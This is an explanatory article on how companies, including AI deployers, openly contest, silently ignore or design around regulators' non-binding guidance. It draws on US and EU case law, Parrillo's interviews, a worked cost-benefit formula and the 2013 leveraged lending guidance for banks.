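# What happens when AI deployers openly contest a regulator's non-binding interpretation of the rules

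## What a regulator's non-binding interpretation is

Laws leave questions open, and the regulators who enforce them publish their own answers in guidelines, bulletins, circulars, letters and lists of frequently asked questions. Most of these documents have no legal force of their own. A company that disagrees with one can lobby for a change, go to court, or say openly that the regulator has misread the law and carry on as before. Companies that deploy artificial intelligence face the same choice, since legislators have left much of the detail of AI rules to documents of this kind, among them the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act. ("Deployer" here means any company that puts an AI system into use or on the market; the AI Act uses the word more narrowly.)

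For example, in March 2010 the US Department of Labor published an interpretation of the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. According to the law firm Proskauer, in *Supreme Court Rules That Agency Interpretive Rules Are Not Subject to Notice*, this reversed the department's earlier position that mortgage loan officers were administrative staff exempt from overtime pay. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group for lenders, rejected the new interpretation and sued, arguing that the department should have consulted the public before changing its position. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the department, but cautioned that an interpretive rule, its term for guidance that explains a law, does not have the "force and effect of law".

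Guidance is a regulator's published interpretation of a law, and it creates no legal duty of its own, whatever the document is called. A binding rule, such as a statute or a regulation that a regulator adopts under powers from the legislature, does create duties. A binding act is a decision, order or judgment that applies the law to a particular party, such as a company, which must obey it unless a court or other authority overturns it. Legally, a company can break only the underlying rule, not the guidance, and whether it has broken that rule remains a matter of opinion until there is a binding act.

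### Legal weight in the United States

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires a federal agency to publish a proposed regulation and take public comments before it adopts a final text, a procedure called notice and comment. Congress exempted "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" from this procedure. According to the Justice Department's 1947 manual on the Act, an agency issues an interpretive rule to explain to the public how it reads the statutes and regulations it administers, and a policy statement to explain how it proposes to use a discretionary power.

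Nicholas Parrillo, in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), found universal agreement that policy statements should not bind anyone, but confusion about whether interpretive rules can. Some courts require an agency to keep an open mind in each case when it applies an interpretive rule. More courts let the agency apply the rule as rigidly as a regulation, provided that its content follows from the underlying law.

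How a judge treats guidance depends heavily on whether it interprets a statute or one of the agency's own regulations. For statutes, the test comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), in which the Supreme Court called the agency's views a body of experience that courts could turn to for help. *After Chevron* (2024), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that judges were not to defer automatically under *Skidmore*. The weight of an interpretation depends on how thorough the agency was, how sound its reasoning is, and whether it has kept the same view over time. An interpretation like the Labor Department's in 2010, which reversed the department's earlier position, would lose weight because of the change.

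For forty years courts often went further under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, which required judges to accept any "permissible" agency reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read the words differently. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court abolished that doctrine. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still draw on the agency's view, which is especially useful if the agency formed it around the time of enactment and has held it ever since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. But Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, for example with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", and the court then polices the limits of that discretion.

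*Loper Bright* changed little for guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Kisor v. Wilkie* notes that *Chevron* deference generally went only to readings in documents with the force of law, such as regulations that had passed through notice and comment. Guidance on a statute mostly had *Skidmore* weight before 2024, as it does now. How much that weight amounts to is unsettled, and Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) reported that appeals courts had begun to diverge on it. Lucero's *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (2026) quotes a Justice Department attorney as saying that appellate courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes since the ruling. The department has an interest in saying so because it defends agencies in court, but a company still takes a considerable risk if it expects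 judges to side with it simply because *Chevron* is gone.

Guidance on a regulation can carry more weight. The Transportation Security Administration, for instance, makes airline passengers carry liquids, gels and aerosols in containers smaller than 3.4 ounces. Does that cover a jar of truffle pâté? Justice Elena Kagan used the example in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) to illustrate how a regulation can have more than one reasonable reading. In such cases American courts have often accepted the agency's own reading, a practice that lawyers call *Auer* deference after a case of 1997, and they have extended it to non-binding memoranda. The Court kept the practice in *Kisor* but tightened the conditions:

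- The judge must exhaust the ordinary tools of interpretation and still find the regulation genuinely ambiguous.
- The agency's reading must be reasonable, and it must be the agency's official position rather than an ad hoc statement.
- The question must fall within the agency's expertise.
- The reading must reflect the agency's considered judgment, which excludes arguments of convenience in a lawsuit and new readings that take companies by unfair surprise.

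Kagan wrote, in a part of the opinion that three other justices joined, that even when a court defers to an agency's interpretation, the agency must base enforcement on the regulation and never on the interpretation.

This form of deference may not last. On 13 October 2026, the Supreme Court heard *Beaird v. United States* (docketed 2025), a criminal case about how far judges must defer to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines. The existing rule rests on an analogy with *Auer*, so the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Beaird v. United States*, asked the Court to overrule *Auer* and *Kisor* and leave agencies with only *Skidmore* respect. According to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*, the justices appeared sceptical of ending deference to the commentary, and some worried that thousands of prisoners would ask for new sentences.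 The docket listed no decision by 2 December 2026.

### Legal weight in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The leading European case began in a Brussels labour tribunal, where Salvatore Grimaldi relied on European Commission recommendations in a dispute over an occupational disease. In *Case C-322/88* (1989), the European Court of Justice held that such recommendations create no rights that a person can enforce in a national court, because the Commission did not intend them to bind. But national courts must consider them when deciding disputes, particularly when they clarify national measures that implement them or when they supplement binding European provisions. A judge may still disagree with a recommendation after considering it. This duty is slightly firmer than the American rule in *Skidmore*, under which judges "may" turn to an agency's views.

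*Grimaldi* concerned recommendations, which the EU treaties list among the institutions' legal acts. Guidelines are not on that list, so the ruling applies to them only by analogy.

The EU treaties give the Court of Justice, rather than the Commission or national regulators, final authority over what EU law means. National courts can refer questions of interpretation to it. The Court described this arrangement in Case C-221/88. An interpretation that every regulator in Europe shares may still be wrong, but a company that contests it may have to go through a regulator's decision and a national appeal before the question reaches the Court.

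British regulators, especially in finance, pair guidance with broad principles. The Financial Conduct Authority binds firms to a few broad principles, including a duty to pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. Guidance in its Handbook explains what the authority thinks a principle requires in particular circumstances. Departing from the guidance is not in itself a breach, but firms must still comply with the principle, and one as broad as fair treatment gives the authority plenty of room to condemn the same practice. A firm that disputes the guidance is therefore disputing what the principle requires, and if the two sides cannot agree, a court decides.

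### Why regulators use guidance, and why it can bind in practice

The obvious attraction of guidance is speed. At a 2016 U.S. Senate hearing, *Examining the Use of Agency Regulatory Guidance, Part II*, the chairman, James Lankford, said Congress had exempted guidance from rulemaking procedure because agencies needed to get timely information to the people affected. Guidance is also easier to revise, which helps when a technology changes faster than the rules. Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian policy group, told the hearing that the Federal Aviation Administration had just issued a 624-page rule on drones and, by his count, still anticipated new guidance in at least six areas.

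Companies also want guidance, because they would rather know how an official reads an ambiguous clause before they build a product than after. So agencies produce an enormous amount of it. Nobody has a complete count, but Parrillo cites estimates that an American agency's guidance fills twenty, forty or even two hundred times as many pages as its regulations.

The main complaint about guidance is that agencies can issue it so easily. Lankford objected that an agency can change guidance at will when a new administration arrives. Senator Heidi Heitkamp said she had seen agencies use it both to provide welcome clarification and as a shortcut around rulemaking. Paul Noe, an industry representative who had worked on regulatory review at the White House, recalled that staff there sometimes first learned of new guidance from the *Washington Post*.

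Guidance creates no duties, but people still feel bound by it, partly because agency staff are generally expected to follow it. Noe described a White House bulletin, still in force in 2016, that required staff to keep inappropriate mandatory language out of guidance and not to depart from guidance without good reason and a supervisor's agreement. An official who follows both instructions will word guidance as suggestions but apply it in most cases.

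Guidance shows a company how the regulator is likely to act, and the regulator can investigate, refuse a permit or seek penalties under the binding law that the guidance interprets. A company that departs from the guidance risks a court rejecting its reading of the law, and the penalties may then cover everything it did during the dispute. Parrillo, who interviewed 135 officials, industry figures and advocates, concluded that companies often face overwhelming practical pressure to comply, mostly because of how legislators designed the regulatory scheme rather than bad faith among officials.

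### Open contest, silent non-compliance and redesign

Pressure does not always work, and companies that resist it do so in different ways. Suppose a law requires companies to audit any system that makes "automated decisions" about job applicants. The regulator publishes guidance interpreting that phrase to include software that only ranks applicants for a human recruiter.

Company A writes to the regulator that ranking applicants does not count as making a decision about them, and keeps selling its ranking software without an audit. This is open contest, which means stating, publicly or to the regulator, that the interpretation is wrong while continuing the disputed practice. Company B also skips the audit but tells nobody, which is silent non-compliance. Company C replaces the ranking with an alphabetical list of applicants, so its product falls outside the law under either interpretation.

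These choices create different problems for a regulator. Company A has identified itself and supplied a legal argument to answer. Company B has done neither, so the regulator will discover the compliance gap, the difference between the guidance and what companies do, only by examining products on the market. Company C may need no enforcement, but its redesign does not clarify what "automated decisions" means.

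In practice, these responses are harder to tell apart. A company may stay silent until an investigator writes to it, and only then openly contest the interpretation by defending its practice as lawful. A redesign can also be superficial. If Company C dropped the numerical ranking but shaded the best candidates green, the regulator could fairly reply that nothing had changed.

### Measuring how long a dispute takes

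Two measurements make it possible to compare disputes from different industries. *Time to binding act* runs from publication of the interpretation to the first binding act that applies it. *Time to changed conduct* runs from the same date until the disputed practice stops or the regulator gives up its reading. For Company A, an invented timeline might look like this:

| Date | Event | Months since publication |
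|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | The regulator publishes its guidance | 0 |
| April 2030 | Company A rejects the reading and carries on | 3 |
| January 2031 | The regulator sends a formal request for information | 12 |
| July 2031 | The regulator orders an audit; Company A appeals and a court suspends the order | 18 |
| January 2033 | The court upholds the order | 36 |
| April 2033 | Company A stops selling unaudited software | 39 |

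The time to binding act is 18 months, and the time to changed conduct is 39 months. The request for information does not count as the binding act, even if Company A has to answer it, because the regulator is only demanding documents and has not yet applied its interpretation. The order of July 2031 does count, and the two times differ because the order's suspension delays its effect on the company.

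A short time to changed conduct does not necessarily mean the regulator succeeded. If the regulator had withdrawn the guidance in January 2032, the figure would have been 24 months, even though Company A had not changed its software. Some disputes never produce a binding act, so they have no figure for the first measurement. If a dispute is still running, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum.

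### How the cases were chosen

The disputes compared here come from banking, privacy, transport, health and AI. Each involves a published interpretation with a known date, companies that did not follow it, and enough of a public record to trace what happened next. They are grouped by the lever that ended them. A lever is any power or pressure that can change a company's conduct, such as a capital charge, a fine, a court ruling or a suspended permit. Many of the cases do not involve AI, because most disputes over AI guidance are too recent to have ended.

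The disputes that became public are not a random sample. Parrillo warns that courts review very little guidance, that the few documents they do review are probably untypical, and that companies needing a licence from an agency have particular reason to avoid suing it. Disagreements that end with a phone call or a private meeting leave little record to study. The public disputes are therefore likely to be longer and more bitter than most, so their durations are a poor guide to how quickly regulators and companies usually settle disagreements over guidance.

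## Why companies contest an interpretation openly, and when it pays

Most companies follow guidance most of the time, including guidance their own lawyers doubt. To find out why, Parrillo conducted interviews between September 2016 and July 2017, most lasting 60 to 90 minutes. About half of the interviewees worked in industry and a quarter in federal agencies, and most of the rest came from advocacy groups and unions. He began with well-connected people at the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, and asked them to name others who had experience with guidance.

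This method suits a subject that leaves few written records, but it cannot measure how common a practice is. Edward Rubin, who reviewed the study for Jotwell in 2022, accepted that limit but was convinced when several people with decades of experience described a practice as widespread. Finding interviewees through personal referral also favours well-connected people, and nearly half the interviewees were experts on two agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The study is probably a better guide to large companies and their lawyers than to small firms.

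### Why most companies comply

The pressure to follow guidance is greatest when a company needs the regulator's permission. A drug maker cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and it may invest tens or hundreds of millions of dollars before the agency decides. If it ignores the agency's guidance on study design, it may learn only after running the studies that the agency will not accept them. One former senior FDA official told Parrillo that the way to win approval is to find out what the agency wants and do it without arguing.

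A regulator can put as much pressure on a company by delaying an approval as by refusing it. Carmakers need an EPA emissions certificate before they can ship a new model, and a wait of a year or two is enough for a competitor to get ahead. A paper mill has to renew its emissions permit every five years, but its old permit stays valid while the agency considers the application, so the mill is freer to argue. A regulator also has less leverage once it has granted lasting permission. An agency official said that pesticide makers do whatever the EPA asks before it registers a product, but can refuse its requests afterwards.

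Companies that deal with a regulator continuously have a different reason to comply. Banking rules are so complicated that every bank breaks some of them, and a bank wants its examiners to treat those breaches as honest mistakes. A former senior Federal Reserve official therefore advised banks never to tell an examiner that a document was "only guidance". A dispute with one agency can also affect how another treats the company. When one bank disagreed with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another regulator refused to let the bank grow until it settled.

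Some interviewees thought companies exaggerated this danger. A former senior federal official said that the FDA staff who review new drugs would not even know a company was in a dispute with the agency's enforcement staff. But a company that fears retaliation will comply whether or not the fear is justified. There is also some evidence that a company benefits from an agency's goodwill. Parrillo cites a statistical study covering 1993 to 2003 in which companies that reported their own Clean Air Act violations faced fewer inspections afterwards.

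Whether a company openly contests an interpretation also depends heavily on who makes the decision inside the company. Federal sentencing guidelines have encouraged companies to build compliance programmes since 1991, and large firms have hired compliance officers by the hundred. Many of these officers are not lawyers, and they seldom care whether an instruction comes from a regulation or from guidance. Drug companies also have regulatory affairs departments that manage relations with the FDA. Coleen Klasmeier, who headed the FDA practice at the law firm Sidley Austin, told Parrillo that staff in these departments saw disagreement with the agency as failure, so many problems with guidance were never raised. For a company to contest guidance openly, someone more senior probably has to overrule these employees.

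Finally, a company may fear enforcement, depending on the chance that the regulator notices, the cost of a defence, the chance of losing and the size of the penalty. An investigation can do damage before any verdict. According to research that Parrillo reviews, companies accused of accounting fraud lost about seven times as much in market value as they later paid in penalties, damages and settlements, while those accused of environmental offences lost only about as much as they later paid. The reason seems to be that fraud drives away a company's own investors and customers, while pollution mostly harms other people.

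Some penalties are so severe that organisations facing them won't contest a regulator's interpretation. Hospitals that lose access to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, can close within months. Fines often deter large companies much less. A former banking consultant told Parrillo that a fine would matter to a bank only if it was bigger than agencies would realistically impose for arguably legal conduct. Companies that openly contest guidance usually have an arguable case, so fines may deter them least.

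### Where companies ignore guidance

Compliance is much weaker where these pressures are missing. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration does not approve anything in advance. It has so few inspectors that the average employer can expect a visit about once a century, and its fines are often between $3,000 and $5,000. John Newquist, who worked there for 29 years, told Parrillo that the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". By contrast, inspectors from a separate agency visit each mine four times a year, and mine operators accept guidance as a normal part of business.

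The Federal Trade Commission has had similar trouble with consumer protection. David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, described how it sued about 25 fraudulent debt-settlement businesses, proving each case individually, while many others carried on. The others stopped only after the commission adopted a binding rule that defined the illegal conduct and made enforcement quick.

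Most non-compliance with workplace safety guidance is silent. A small builder who has never read the guidance has no legal position to defend. The open challenges came mainly from trade associations, their lawyers and a few sophisticated companies. Baruch Fellner, a lawyer who led major challenges, said that getting companies to support one was often "like pulling teeth". Few want to pay for a challenge because, if it succeeds, it helps every employer, including those that contributed nothing.

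Weak enforcement alone therefore does not lead a company to contest an interpretation openly. The company also needs enough money at stake to justify the legal fees and the attention.

### A formula for the decision

An executive at a drug manufacturer told Parrillo that the company weighed the benefits of departing from guidance against the probability of enforcement multiplied by the damage it would do. A simple formula makes that comparison explicit. Open contest pays when

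**g × T > q × w × (F + R) + S**

where:

- *g* is the monthly gain from the disputed practice;
- *T* is the number of months until a binding act;
- *q* is the chance that the regulator acts;
- *w* is the chance that its interpretation is upheld if it does;
- *F* is the fine;
- *R* is redress, such as refunds to customers;
- *S* is the harm to the company's other dealings with the regulator.

The left side is what the company earns while the dispute lasts, and the right side is what it can expect to lose. The company pays the fine and redress only if the regulator acts and wins, so the formula multiplies those costs by the probabilities of both. It doesn't multiply *S* by them because a regulator can become less cooperative without ever bringing a case.

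A hypothetical company earns €20 million a month from a disputed practice. It estimates a 60% chance that the regulator will act and a 70% chance that the regulator will then win, so the chance of a fine is 42%. The fine would be €400 million, with no redress or other harm, which makes the expected fine €168 million. The company earns that much in 8.4 months, so contesting the interpretation pays if the binding act takes longer than that.

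If it takes four years, the company earns €960 million in that time, and the fine would have to exceed about €2.29 billion (€960 million divided by 0.42) to deter the company.

The strength of the company's legal argument makes little difference here. Even if the company were certain to lose any case (*w* = 1), the expected fine would rise to only €240 million, or 12 months' gain. Over four years, the company would still profit from contesting an interpretation it knew to be correct.

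Making the company hand back everything it earned would not be enough either. If redress were €960 million on top of the €400 million fine, the expected cost would be 42% of €1.36 billion, or about €571 million, well below the gain. Redress that only cancels the gain cannot deter by itself unless the regulator is certain to act and win, because the company keeps the money if the regulator doesn't act or loses.

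### What each lever changes

Regulators can change different terms of the formula. The table starts from the same invented company and changes one term at a time.

| Lever | Term | Invented change | Contest pays after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8.4 months |
| Capital charge that makes the practice less profitable | g | €20m to €10m | 16.8 months |
| Checks across a whole market | q | 0.6 to 0.9 | 12.6 months |
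| Court ruling against a similar company | w | 0.7 to 0.95 | 11.4 months |
| Larger fine | F | €400m to €800m | 16.8 months |
| Refunds to customers | R | €0 to €300m | 14.7 months |
| Refusal of other approvals | S | €0 to €200m | 18.4 months |

If a binding act took four years, no single one of these changes would deter the company, but all six together would, because they raise the threshold to about 114 months. A regulator that could suspend the company's permit after six months would need none of them, because the company would have earned €120 million by then, less than the expected fine of €168 million.

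*S* is the hardest term to estimate because it covers favours that a regulator may never openly withdraw. As a rough guide, the former banking consultant told Parrillo that a bank would not antagonise its regulator over a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million, but might over one worth $100 million.

Ending *T* at the binding act is also right only if the company stops then. If a court suspends the order during an appeal, the gain continues, so *T* should run until the company changes its conduct. In the invented timeline of Company A, that would raise *T* from 18 months to 39.

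### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, the chance of enforcement is fixed, but a company that announces its disagreement makes enforcement more likely. Even so, a company often can't keep its disagreement quiet. For instance, anyone can see how a large website asks for consent, and the company's customers and investors may want to know why it thinks the practice is legal. A reasoned public position may also help the company answer an accusation that it knowingly broke the law. A healthcare lawyer told Parrillo that ignoring guidance was a "bad fact" in criminal cases, where intent matters.

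The formula also leaves out what the company gains by winning. If a court rejects the regulator's interpretation, the company can continue the practice without the threat of a fine, perhaps for decades. This makes contesting the interpretation more attractive, especially to a company that expects to stay in the business that long. Competitors benefit from the ruling too, but they may have lost customers to the company while they complied.

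A public dispute may damage a company's reputation and frighten customers, as with fraud, or customers may hardly notice it. The people who decide may also face different risks from the company. Shareholders ultimately pay the fine, while an employee who developed the disputed product may see their career suffer when the regulator opens a case. The drug company executive who described the calculation also asked how strong the legal justification was and what the practice would do for public health. Some companies would not break the law even if they expected to profit from it, which the formula does not account for.

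### Why a company often cannot sue first

A company that doubts an interpretation could, in principle, ask for an exception or take the regulator to court. But agencies often refuse exceptions. Parrillo found that they worry about complaints from competitors, accusations of favouritism and many similar requests. Going to court is also difficult, because guidance has no legal force for a judge to remove.

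In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, the umbrella body for the privacy regulators that enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), published an opinion on "consent or pay" models, in which users of a large online platform must either accept tracking for personalised advertising or pay a fee. The opinion suggested that platforms should consider offering a further option, free of charge. Meta sued the board, asking the EU's General Court to annul the opinion and order the board to pay compensation, according to the official notice in EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 27 June 2024* (2024).

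The court dismissed the case, T-319/24, on 29 April 2025 without deciding whether the board had read the law correctly. Barczentewicz explained in *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR* that the court considered the opinion non-binding and found that it had no direct legal consequences for Meta. The compensation claim also failed. Lexis+ reported that a Meta representative expressed disappointment that the court would not rule on whether the opinion was valid.

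Meta appealed on 10 July 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Meta appeals to CJEU against General Court order* (2025). MLex's *Meta’s appeal over ‘consent or pay’ rejection published by top EU Court* (2025) quotes Meta's complaint of "contradictory and insufficient reasoning". As of early December 2026, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, does not appear to have published a ruling on the appeal (C-454/25 P).

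Meta lost, but it still gained something from the case. Barczentewicz quotes a passage in which the General Court read the opinion as calling for "in-depth consideration" of "consent or pay" models "rather than censuring" them across the board. A platform can cite that passage to defend its own version of the model.

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, got further because it challenged a binding decision. In December 2018, the Irish privacy regulator began investigating whether WhatsApp told people enough about how it used their data. Other national regulators objected to the Irish draft decision, so the board settled the dispute in Binding Decision 1/2021. It found additional breaches and told the Irish regulator to reconsider the fines, which eventually came to €225 million.

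WhatsApp asked the General Court to annul the board's decision. In December 2022 that court refused to hear the case because it saw the decision as only a step towards the Irish regulator's decision, which WhatsApp could challenge in Ireland. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling, as explained in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR* (2026). The board's decision bound the national regulators and was its final position on the disputed points. It also affected WhatsApp directly, because the Irish regulator could not change the result. The Court of Justice sent the case, C-97/23 P, back to the General Court to decide whether WhatsApp had broken the law. Meta has also asked the General Court to annul the binding decision behind its €390 million advertising fine, according to DAC Beachcroft.

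A company can challenge an EU body's binding decision, but it will normally face one only if it continues the disputed practice and a regulator pursues it. If it follows the board's non-binding opinion instead, there may never be a decision to challenge. Barczentewicz calls this an "accountability loophole" that lets the board influence companies without direct review by EU judges, and doubts that indirect review after enforcement would be quick or thorough enough to help. Barczentewicz is a fierce critic of the board, but companies would have the same incentive to continue a disputed practice even if every opinion the board published were correct.

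American companies face a milder version of the problem. A court can strike down guidance that is in effect a binding rule, but judges mostly look for mandatory words such as "shall", and agencies have learned to avoid them. A company can also argue that officials apply the guidance rigidly whatever its wording. Parrillo found only one appeals court ruling that clearly struck down guidance on that ground alone.

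### How a regulator's delay can help the company

When a regulator is slow to act, the company earns more, and in the United States the delay may also weaken the regulator's case. Even before *Kisor*, the Supreme Court applied the condition about unfair surprise in *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), a case about overtime pay for drug companies' sales representatives. The industry had long treated them as exempt, and the Labor Department had never acted against this practice until it argued in court briefs that they were not. The Court refused to defer to an interpretation that would have made companies liable for years of conduct the department had left alone. It then interpreted the rules itself and ruled for the company.

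In the formula, this kind of delay lowers *w*. If the regulator in the invented example had a 50% chance of winning instead of 70%, the expected fine would fall to €120 million, and contesting would pay after six months.

The argument removes the extra weight that a court might give to the agency's view, but the court can still reach the same view independently. It works best for conduct before the guidance appeared, because a company that has read the guidance and disputed it can hardly claim to be surprised. The company could still point out that the regulator knew about the practice for years and did nothing, but that argument is weaker, particularly if the regulator kept repeating its interpretation.

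### A useful test or a way to buy time?

There is a good case that openly contesting a regulator's interpretation improves the law. Regulators make mistakes, and if every company complies, no court gets the chance to correct them. One lawyer Parrillo interviewed described draft FDA guidance that the industry tried to follow even though, in her view, it contradicted the agency's own regulation.

Bad guidance can also harm people outside the companies. The former banking consultant, who wanted banks to offer more services to poor people, said many promising ideas were worth too little for a bank to risk a dispute with its regulator. Guidance against risky lending could therefore block these ideas, even if the bank had a reasonable legal argument for going ahead.

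But this example also shows why open contest is an unreliable way to find mistakes. Banks would not contest the guidance on small loans, however doubtful it was, but they would fight over a $100 million business. The disputes that reach court are those with the most money at stake, not necessarily those where the regulator is most likely to be wrong. As the invented example showed, four years of delay can make it profitable to contest an interpretation that is certainly right.

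A company can also gain political support while a dispute continues. Some companies grow as fast as they can in a legal grey area and then ask for rules that suit them. The legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry call this "regulatory entrepreneurship", meaning a business for which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Uber, which launched self-driving cars in San Francisco in 2016 without a state permit, is a well-known example. Once such a service has many loyal customers, a regulator that tries to shut it down may face a backlash from them and from politicians. Parrillo notes that this risk sometimes prevents agencies from using their most severe penalties, even when the law allows them.

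This strategy is not always bad for the public, since an old rule may protect existing businesses more than their customers. But legislators can change such a rule without a company ignoring it first, and the people the rule protects bear the risk in the meantime.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company wants an answer or a delay. A company that mainly wants an answer has good reason to hand over documents promptly, agree on the facts and ask for an early ruling. It might also limit the disputed practice until a court decides. A company that mainly wants a delay has the opposite incentives, because it can keep profiting from the practice while the case continues. Even so, a long court battle is weak evidence of bad faith. WhatsApp was right that it could sue over the board's decision, but it spent more than four years establishing that.

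## Day-to-day supervision: banks and the leveraged lending guidance

A bank that disputes its regulator's interpretation must still deal with examiners, who regularly return, read its loan files and grade its management. In two long disputes over leveraged lending, one in the United States and one in the euro area, regulators relied on this access instead of writing a new rule.

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt, or will once it borrows. Lenders usually compare the debt with the company's EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), a rough measure of the cash it produces in a year. A company with EBITDA of $100 million and debts of $650 million has leverage of 6.5 times. Many leveraged loans pay for buyouts, in which an investment firm buys a company largely with borrowed money that the company itself then owes.

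The bank that arranges such a loan earns a fee and usually syndicates the loan, selling most of it to other lenders and investors. It may therefore care less about whether the borrower can repay in seven years than about whether investors will buy the loan next month. If investors lose interest before the sale, the bank has to keep the loan. Regulators also worry about the loans that banks sell, because a bad loan can harm whoever holds it. Elliot Ganz of the LSTA, the American loan market's trade association, told SFNet that after the 2008 financial crisis regulators were clearly concerned about loans made for sale as well as those that banks kept.

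### How a supervisor presses a bank without a new rule

Supervision means continuous oversight by a regulator with regular access to a company's records and staff. American examiners review individual loans and rate them "pass" or, if they see problems, "special mention", "substandard" or "doubtful". According to the law firm White & Case, in *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*, a bank that made loans below "pass" risked criticism from its examiners and possibly a downgrade of its own rating for unsafe lending, even if it intended to sell them all.

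A poor rating can prevent a bank from buying a competitor or entering a new business. Ratings also depend on the regulator's criteria, which can change. Campbell (2026) reported in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* that the Federal Reserve considered roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion of assets well managed, a sharp increase from 2024. Some of that improvement presumably came from the revised system rather than from better management.

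A regulator can also raise a bank's capital requirement, the amount of funding that must come from shareholders and other investors who absorb losses first. The requirement is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. If the requirement rose by 0.2 percentage points, a hypothetical bank with €300 billion of risk-weighted assets would need €600 million more capital. If that capital costs 6 percentage points a year more than ordinary borrowing, the increase costs the bank about €36 million a year. The bank keeps the €600 million, which it would not if it had paid that sum as a fine, but the yearly cost continues until the regulator removes the increase.

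In the formula for open contest, a bad rating raises *S*, the harm to the bank's other dealings with the regulator, and a capital charge lowers *g*, the monthly gain from the practice. The regulator can use either one without proving that the bank departed from guidance. Banks have a legal duty to operate safely, so the examiner only has to conclude that a loan or a whole line of business is unsafe.

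### What the American agencies asked for in 2013

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share the supervision of American banks. In March 2012 they proposed new guidance on leveraged lending to replace a text from 2001. They had seen enormous growth in these loans, weaker protection for lenders, and some banks that could not quickly add up their exposures. They received only 16 public comment letters, most of which supported the proposal.

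The agencies published the final text, the *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013), on 21 March 2013 and expected banks to comply by 21 May. They asked each bank to define leveraged lending, set limits on how much it would arrange and keep, write clear standards for approving loans, track the loans it had not yet sold, and test how its portfolio would perform in a recession. They estimated that 75 institutions would have to do this work, and that setting up the systems would take about 86,000 hours in total. The number of institutions was small enough that examiners could realistically check each one.

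Two thresholds attracted most of the attention. The agencies wrote that leverage above six times EBITDA "raises concerns for most industries". The second threshold was for repayment, and examiners would commonly accept a borrower's ability to repay if it could pay off all its senior secured debt, or at least half of its total debt, within five to seven years.

The company with $650 million of debt shows how demanding the second test could be. Repaying half the debt in seven years would take about $46 million a year. At an interest rate of 8%, the company would also owe $52 million in interest in the first year. Together these payments would use $98 million of its $100 million EBITDA, before it paid taxes or replaced equipment. It would probably fail the test unless its earnings grew.

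The guidance left much open. It did not prohibit loans above six times EBITDA or specify which industries fell outside "most". The agencies listed common definitions of a leveraged loan, such as total debt above four times EBITDA or senior debt above three times, but told each bank to choose criteria that suited its own business. When several commenters objected that the agencies were drawing "bright lines", the agencies replied that banks should do their own analysis, but kept the four-times measure because examiners needed a consistent one. They also wrote that the guidance was "not being adopted as a rule" and that it set out their "minimum expectations".

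A bank could therefore make a loan at 6.5 times EBITDA and argue that it had followed the guidance, for example because the borrower's industry was unusually stable or because the bank's own definition of leveraged lending did not cover the loan. Such a bank claims to agree with the regulator's interpretation, so it is not quite contesting it. Vague guidance encourages this response and makes open contest harder to distinguish from ordinary disagreement about a particular loan.

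### What banks did

Banks' leveraged lending rose for about a year and a half after the guidance appeared. The agencies meanwhile received many questions about how the guidance applied, and on 7 November 2014 they published answers to the most frequent ones. They warned that even a new loan could be rated below "pass" if refinancing was the borrower's only viable way to repay.

*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) used records of corporate loans to trace what followed. It compared the largest and most closely supervised banks with other banks and with nonbank lenders such as investment funds. Each bank had its own definition of a leveraged loan, so a comparison like this has to apply one definition to all lenders, and that definition will not exactly match what each bank and its examiners counted.

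The most closely supervised banks cut back on leveraged lending only after the clarifications of November 2014. Their share of the leveraged loan market fell by 11.0 percentage points by number of loans and by 5.4 points by volume. Other banks did not adjust, and nonbanks took over the business. Similarly, term loans to borrowers with weak credit ratings fell notably as a share of regulated banks' new lending only after the clarifications.

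The difference between the two figures suggests that the large banks gave up mostly smaller loans. In a hypothetical market of 100 loans worth $100 billion, the average loan is $1 billion. If the large banks lost 11 loans worth $5.4 billion, those loans averaged about $490 million, roughly half the market average. This may be because banks were more willing to argue with an examiner over a large fee than a small one, much as Parrillo's banking consultant described, but the figures alone cannot confirm it.

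Leveraged lending moved from the most intensively supervised lenders to those with less supervision or none. This makes the result more convincing, because lending should have fallen at every kind of lender if companies had simply wanted fewer leveraged loans in 2015. The timing also fits, since the decline followed the clarifications rather than the original text.

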